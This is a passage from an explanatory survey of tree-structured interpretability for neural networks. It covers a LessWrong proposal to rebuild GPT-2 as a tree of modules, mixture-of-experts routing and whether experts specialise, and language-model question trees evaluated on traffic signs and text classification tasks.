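With 20 or 100 features, the extracted tree was far more accurate than CART or tree alternating optimization, and it also outperformed the ReLU network. Judging by the accuracies, the tree agreed with the gated network on 89% to 97% of cases with 20 features and 82% to 94% with 100. With 500 features, the gated network mostly failed to learn the pattern, so there was little to extract. The recovered splits are oblique, like those that generated the labels, so a person would still have to interpret a weighted sum of up to 100 features at each split.

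Real data rarely come from a tree like this. Banerjee and colleagues present the extraction as a demonstration that they understand the network's parameters, not as a new way to learn trees. On 20 real tables, the gated network averaged 86.0% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for a random forest and 83.1% for CART. The comparison didn't include the extracted trees, so it doesn't show whether they would keep any of the network's three-point lead over CART.

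## Trees and routing in large language models

A machine-learning engineer has proposed rebuilding a language model as a tree of modules small enough for people to check one at a time, starting with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The proposal, *Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, appeared on the online forum LessWrong in May 2021 or later, since it cites a paper from that month.

The engineer started with a hypothetical future model of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Researchers had by then understood about 50,000 parameters of an image network well enough to rebuild them by hand, and the engineer hoped this limit would soon rise to 500,000. Dividing the model into pieces of that size would give 3 × 10¹⁴ / 5 × 10⁵ = 6 × 10⁸ pieces. Nobody can inspect 600 million pieces, so the plan also requires shrinking the model about a thousandfold, to 500,000 modules of 500,000 parameters each. The engineer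 thought this plausible but hadn't tested it. At one module per day, one person would still need about 2,000 working years to check them all.

The proposal combines a neural-backed decision tree, which would make the last layer of a trained model readable, with an adaptive neural tree, which would extend the branching to the whole network. The neural-backed tree is hard to apply to language. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a tree with one leaf per token would need about 50,000 splits. Wan and colleagues' trees already lost accuracy with 200 classes.

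For the second idea, the engineer set out seven steps:

1. Copy the layers of the smallest GPT-2 into a tree with random splits.
2. Test both models. They should score almost the same, because every branch still holds the same layers.
3. Train both on the same data, so that the tree learns better splits.
4. Test them again.
5. Show the words that are unusually common at each node as a word cloud.
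6. Compress the information that passes between nodes.
7. Use smaller layers further down the tree.

Step 3 could have the problem that Temel later found in soft trees, where a router gets no gradient while its two branches are identical. Random splits would help if they sent different text to each copy, because the copies would then diverge during training. Size is a more serious obstacle, because a tree that branched in two after each of GPT-2's 12 layers would hold 4,095 layers, each with about 7 million parameters, or 14 times the limit for one module. The engineer expected that layers further down could be smaller because each would handle a simpler part of the data.

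The engineer accepted that the tree would perform somewhat worse and called the loss an "interpretability tax." The engineer argued that even a company focused on short-term profit might accept this loss in exchange for a model that people could check and edit. People could, for example, remove a branch that had specialized in troll comments, or retrain one branch on only the data that reached it. The proposal also includes a demanding test of understanding, in which people rebuild a module by hand, put it into the network, and see whether the whole model can recover its performance after more training.

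By the time of the post, the engineer had updated Tanno and colleagues' code and run it successfully on a few simple tables. A later note mentions a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and progress on some of the ideas, but the GPT-2 tree doesn't seem to have led to any published results.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

The mixture-of-experts layer is the form of learned routing that reached large scale, and the engineer regarded it as a step in the right direction. Noam Shazeer and colleagues designed its modern form in 2017 to make very large networks more efficient, and it has become the dominant way to scale up language models. It developed from the mixtures of experts of the 1990s, which also led to soft decision trees.

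In each layer of an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same block of neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. For a token with features x, the router computes one weighted sum per expert and turns the sums into probabilities gᵢ(x) that add up to one. The layer then runs only the experts with the highest probabilities and combines their outputs Eᵢ(x):

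y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts.

Suppose four experts have weighted sums of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router picks the two highest. The probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the output is 0.64 · E₁(x) + 0.24 · E₂(x), and the model does not run the other two experts.

Mixture-of-experts models use conditional computation on a scale that neural trees never achieved. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that these models can use as little as 2% to 15% of their parameters for each token. An expert applies each of its weights once per token, so skipping an expert saves operations in proportion to its size. Following a single path through the most accurate adaptive neural tree saved only 4% of operations.

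However, the experts don't form a tree, because the model combines their outputs after every layer and the next layer's router chooses again. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, which allows 35,960 combinations per layer and about 10¹⁰⁹ routes through the whole model. Each choice also depends on weighted sums of thousands of unnamed features.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. Designers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use, much like the one in Frosst and Hinton's tree. Lasy and colleagues argue that this penalty can make experts harder to interpret. If a small training batch consists mostly of medical text, the penalty pushes the router to spread the medical tokens over all the experts instead of sending them to a medical one.

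### Whether experts have jobs that people can name

If each expert handled one recognizable kind of text, the router's choices would roughly explain what the model was doing. But the developers of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2023, saw no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts the router chose. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites later work in which routing matched human categories only weakly.

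Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that most experts specialize in narrow jobs rather than the whole subjects people had been looking for. One expert in OLMoE, a small research model, closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another completes chemical word endings such as "-amine." To identify these jobs, they collected the 20 passages in which an expert changed the model's internal state most strongly and had a language model write a one-sentence label. A second language model then used the label to tell 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where it wasn't. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

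They also wrote new sentences to fit the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. But OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts per layer for any token, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, but random choice would leave it out 87.5% of the time, so this control doesn't show that the router uses the expert less often on unrelated text. The useful evidence is that the router consistently chose the expert for the matching sentences.

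Lasy and colleagues reached a different conclusion a few months later. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's activity into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 features would all fall into one group if the expert specialized in one subject, and into about 16.6 groups if they were random. The averages were 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so the features were more closely related than chance would produce but covered far more than one subject. For example, one expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

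They suggest that such odd combinations are efficient. Programming and cooking rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. A label then has to list several unrelated jobs. Their method writes such a list from an expert's features, and it predicted routing better than earlier methods:

| Basis for predicting when an expert is active | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
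|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label from Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Label from Lasy and colleagues' method | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The same kind of label scored above 0.8 in one study and below 0.4 in the other mainly because the tests differ. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. They also drew the active passages from those where the expert had its strongest effect. Lasy and colleagues sampled more widely, made only 15% of the passages active, and required a closer match. A label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" may therefore describe an expert at its most active but miss most of the times the router uses it. Even the better labels are unreliable, and on gpt-oss-20b more than half of the passages selected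 using them were wrong.

This is a problem for the LessWrong idea of editing a model by removing parts. Lasy and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which switching off a small set of experts reliably changed whether a model refused unsafe requests. But an expert that takes part in refusals probably does other things too, and switching it off would also affect those. The experts are also larger than the engineer's modules. OLMoE has 1,024 experts among its 7 billion parameters, or more than 6 million parameters per expert.

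### Training experts to be easier to read

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tried to make the experts readable by design. Unlike a standard mixture of experts, their model, MoE-X, uses ReLU inside each expert, which sets most neurons to exactly zero, and its router prioritizes the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons. With fewer neurons active at once, each is more likely to represent a single concept.

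The tests of MoE-X used models trained on records of chess games, where a neuron's meaning can be compared with the position on the board. The score for how well the neurons reveal the whole position was 0.61 for an ordinary network, 0.73 for a standard mixture of experts and 0.84 for MoE-X. Nearly all of the gain from 0.73 to 0.84 came from ReLU, which reached 0.83 without the new router, so the result is stronger evidence about neurons than about routing. Monet, an earlier model with many small experts that was also designed to be interpretable, scored at most 0.53, below the ordinary network.

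The loss in performance was small. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, on four collections of text. The small version of MoE-X was 2% to 9% worse than a standard mixture of experts on three of them and 3% better on the fourth. The medium version was better on two and worse on two, by at most about 4%. These models are tiny by current standards (the larger has 555 million active parameters), so the effect on a leading model's performance could be quite different. The readability scores for ordinary text also came from a language model rather than from people.

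### Trees whose splits are questions

Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and puts a tree of plain-language questions around it, as Mesabah and colleagues did for images. *Decomposing Visual Classification*, a 2025 study by some of the same researchers, tested such trees on photographs of German traffic signs and on CIFAR-10. The table compares the answers reached through the tree with those the model gave when asked directly for the class.

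| | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 43 | 10 |
| Nodes in the tree | 65 | 19 |
| Greatest depth | 16 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 66.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o, through the tree | 50.1% | 76.0% |

On traffic signs, the score of a second model, Qwen-VL, fell from 39.9% to 22.9%. The tree was better than direct prompting for only 11 of the 43 signs. Including the model's earlier answers in the prompt made the results worse, while adding a description of the image and the classes usually helped.

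Some of the errors came from the tree itself. At one split, the question was whether the sign showed a pedestrian, and the question about a pedestrian with a child came only at a later split. Every sign with a child was therefore classified as an ordinary pedestrian sign, although the model had answered the first question correctly. The model did better on questions about shape and color than on questions about meaning, such as which action a sign prohibits.

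### How small errors add up along a path

A plain decision tree can't backtrack, so one wrong answer usually leads to the wrong leaf. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it answers all n questions on a path correctly with probability pⁿ. For a path of 16 questions, this probability is 44% at 95% accuracy per question, 72% at 98%, and 85% at 99%. To get 95% of such paths right, the model would have to answer 99.7% of the questions correctly.

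In one test, GPT-4o answered about 98% of the traffic-sign questions correctly, but the researchers had told it the name of the sign, so the test measured its knowledge of signs rather than what it could see in a photograph. Many paths are also much shorter than 16 questions. The path to the 20 km/h speed limit has four questions, so at 98% accuracy on each, it would succeed 92% of the time. An overall accuracy of 50% corresponds to about 84% per question on a path of four, or 96% on a path of 16. GPT-4o's accuracy per question from photographs must therefore have been clearly below 98%.

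Errors aren't fully independent. A blurred photograph may cause several wrong answers, so the errors fall on fewer pictures and the overall result is better than the formula predicts.

A balanced tree of yes-or-no questions can separate 43 signs with at most six questions. If each answer is correct 98% of the time, six questions lead to the right sign about 89% of the time. Accuracy falls with each added question, so the 2025 study recommends shallow, wide trees. But a tree with only one question and 43 possible answers is the same as direct prompting and doesn't explain the decision.

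Because errors compound with depth, better answers at each node should help deep trees more than shallow ones. A model newer than GPT-4o might therefore narrow the gap between trees and direct answering, although its direct answers would improve too.

### Choosing questions the model can answer

The best results for question trees come from text. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) learns the questions from labeled examples, much as CART chooses splits. Each node starts with a generic question about whether the example belongs to the positive class. A language model answers it for every training example at the node, and the Gini impurity measures how well the answers separate the classes. The model then compares the examples it sorted correctly with those it didn't, describes the difference, and rewrites the question. After 5 to 20 rounds, the method keeps the version with the lowest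 impurity.

The table shows the accuracy of the best setting for each of five two-class tasks, averaged over four small language models. DSPy is a tool that improves a prompt by adding worked examples. The last column gives the better of two methods that split or build rules on word counts, without a language model.

| Task | Direct prompt | DSPy | Question tree | Word-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
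| Tuberculosis from symptoms | 62.3% | 65.1% | 72.8% | 80.2% |
| Spam | 89.4% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Attempts to bypass a model's safety rules | 84.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 96.8% |
| Bank customers who leave | 49.8% | 54.1% | 65.2% | 63.2% |
| Film reviews | 94.1% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 75.2% |

The question tree beat DSPy by 4.7 points on average, so using a readable tree doesn't always reduce accuracy. About 80% of that lead comes from the tuberculosis and bank tasks, where direct prompting did badly. The tree gained nothing on film reviews, which the models already handled well. Word-based rules did better on two of the five tasks, though a rule that tests how often "nasal" occurs is less informative than a question about symptoms.

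These trees probably worked better than the traffic-sign trees because Grari and colleagues judged each question by the model's actual answers. A question that the model often gets wrong usually separates the classes badly, so the method rewrites it. The text tasks also had only two classes. Even in the depth-4 trees for the tuberculosis task, an average path had only about three questions, so errors had few chances to add up.

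### A readable question with an opaque answer

A reader can tell from a plain-language question what the model was supposed to check, but not how it arrived at "yes" or "no," because each answer comes from an opaque network with billions of parameters. Learning the questions from data can even hide a mismatch between the question and what the model actually checks. Suppose the question at a split is whether a patient is coughing up blood, and the model answers yes whenever the text mentions blood, even from a nosebleed. If most of the training patients who mention blood have tuberculosis, the split has low impurity and stays in the tree. The tree predicts well, but a reader will misunderstand the rule it follows.

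One partial remedy is to let ordinary code answer some of the questions. In *GPTree* (2024), which predicts whether startup founders will succeed, a language model proposes up to three questions per input feature. For some questions, it writes a short Python function that sorts the cases. A person can read the function, and it always gives the same answer for the same input. Such functions work for facts that code can look up or calculate, but not for judging a free-text description of symptoms.

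A person can often check whether the model's answer to a question in the tree is right without knowing how the model reached it. For example, a doctor can read the patient's description and see that it mentions a nosebleed and no cough. A direct prediction of "tuberculosis" gives the doctor no intermediate answers to check. Grari and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons for using a tree, but they didn't test whether readers noticed wrong answers. They judged readability by the length of the questions and paths and by looking at the trees.
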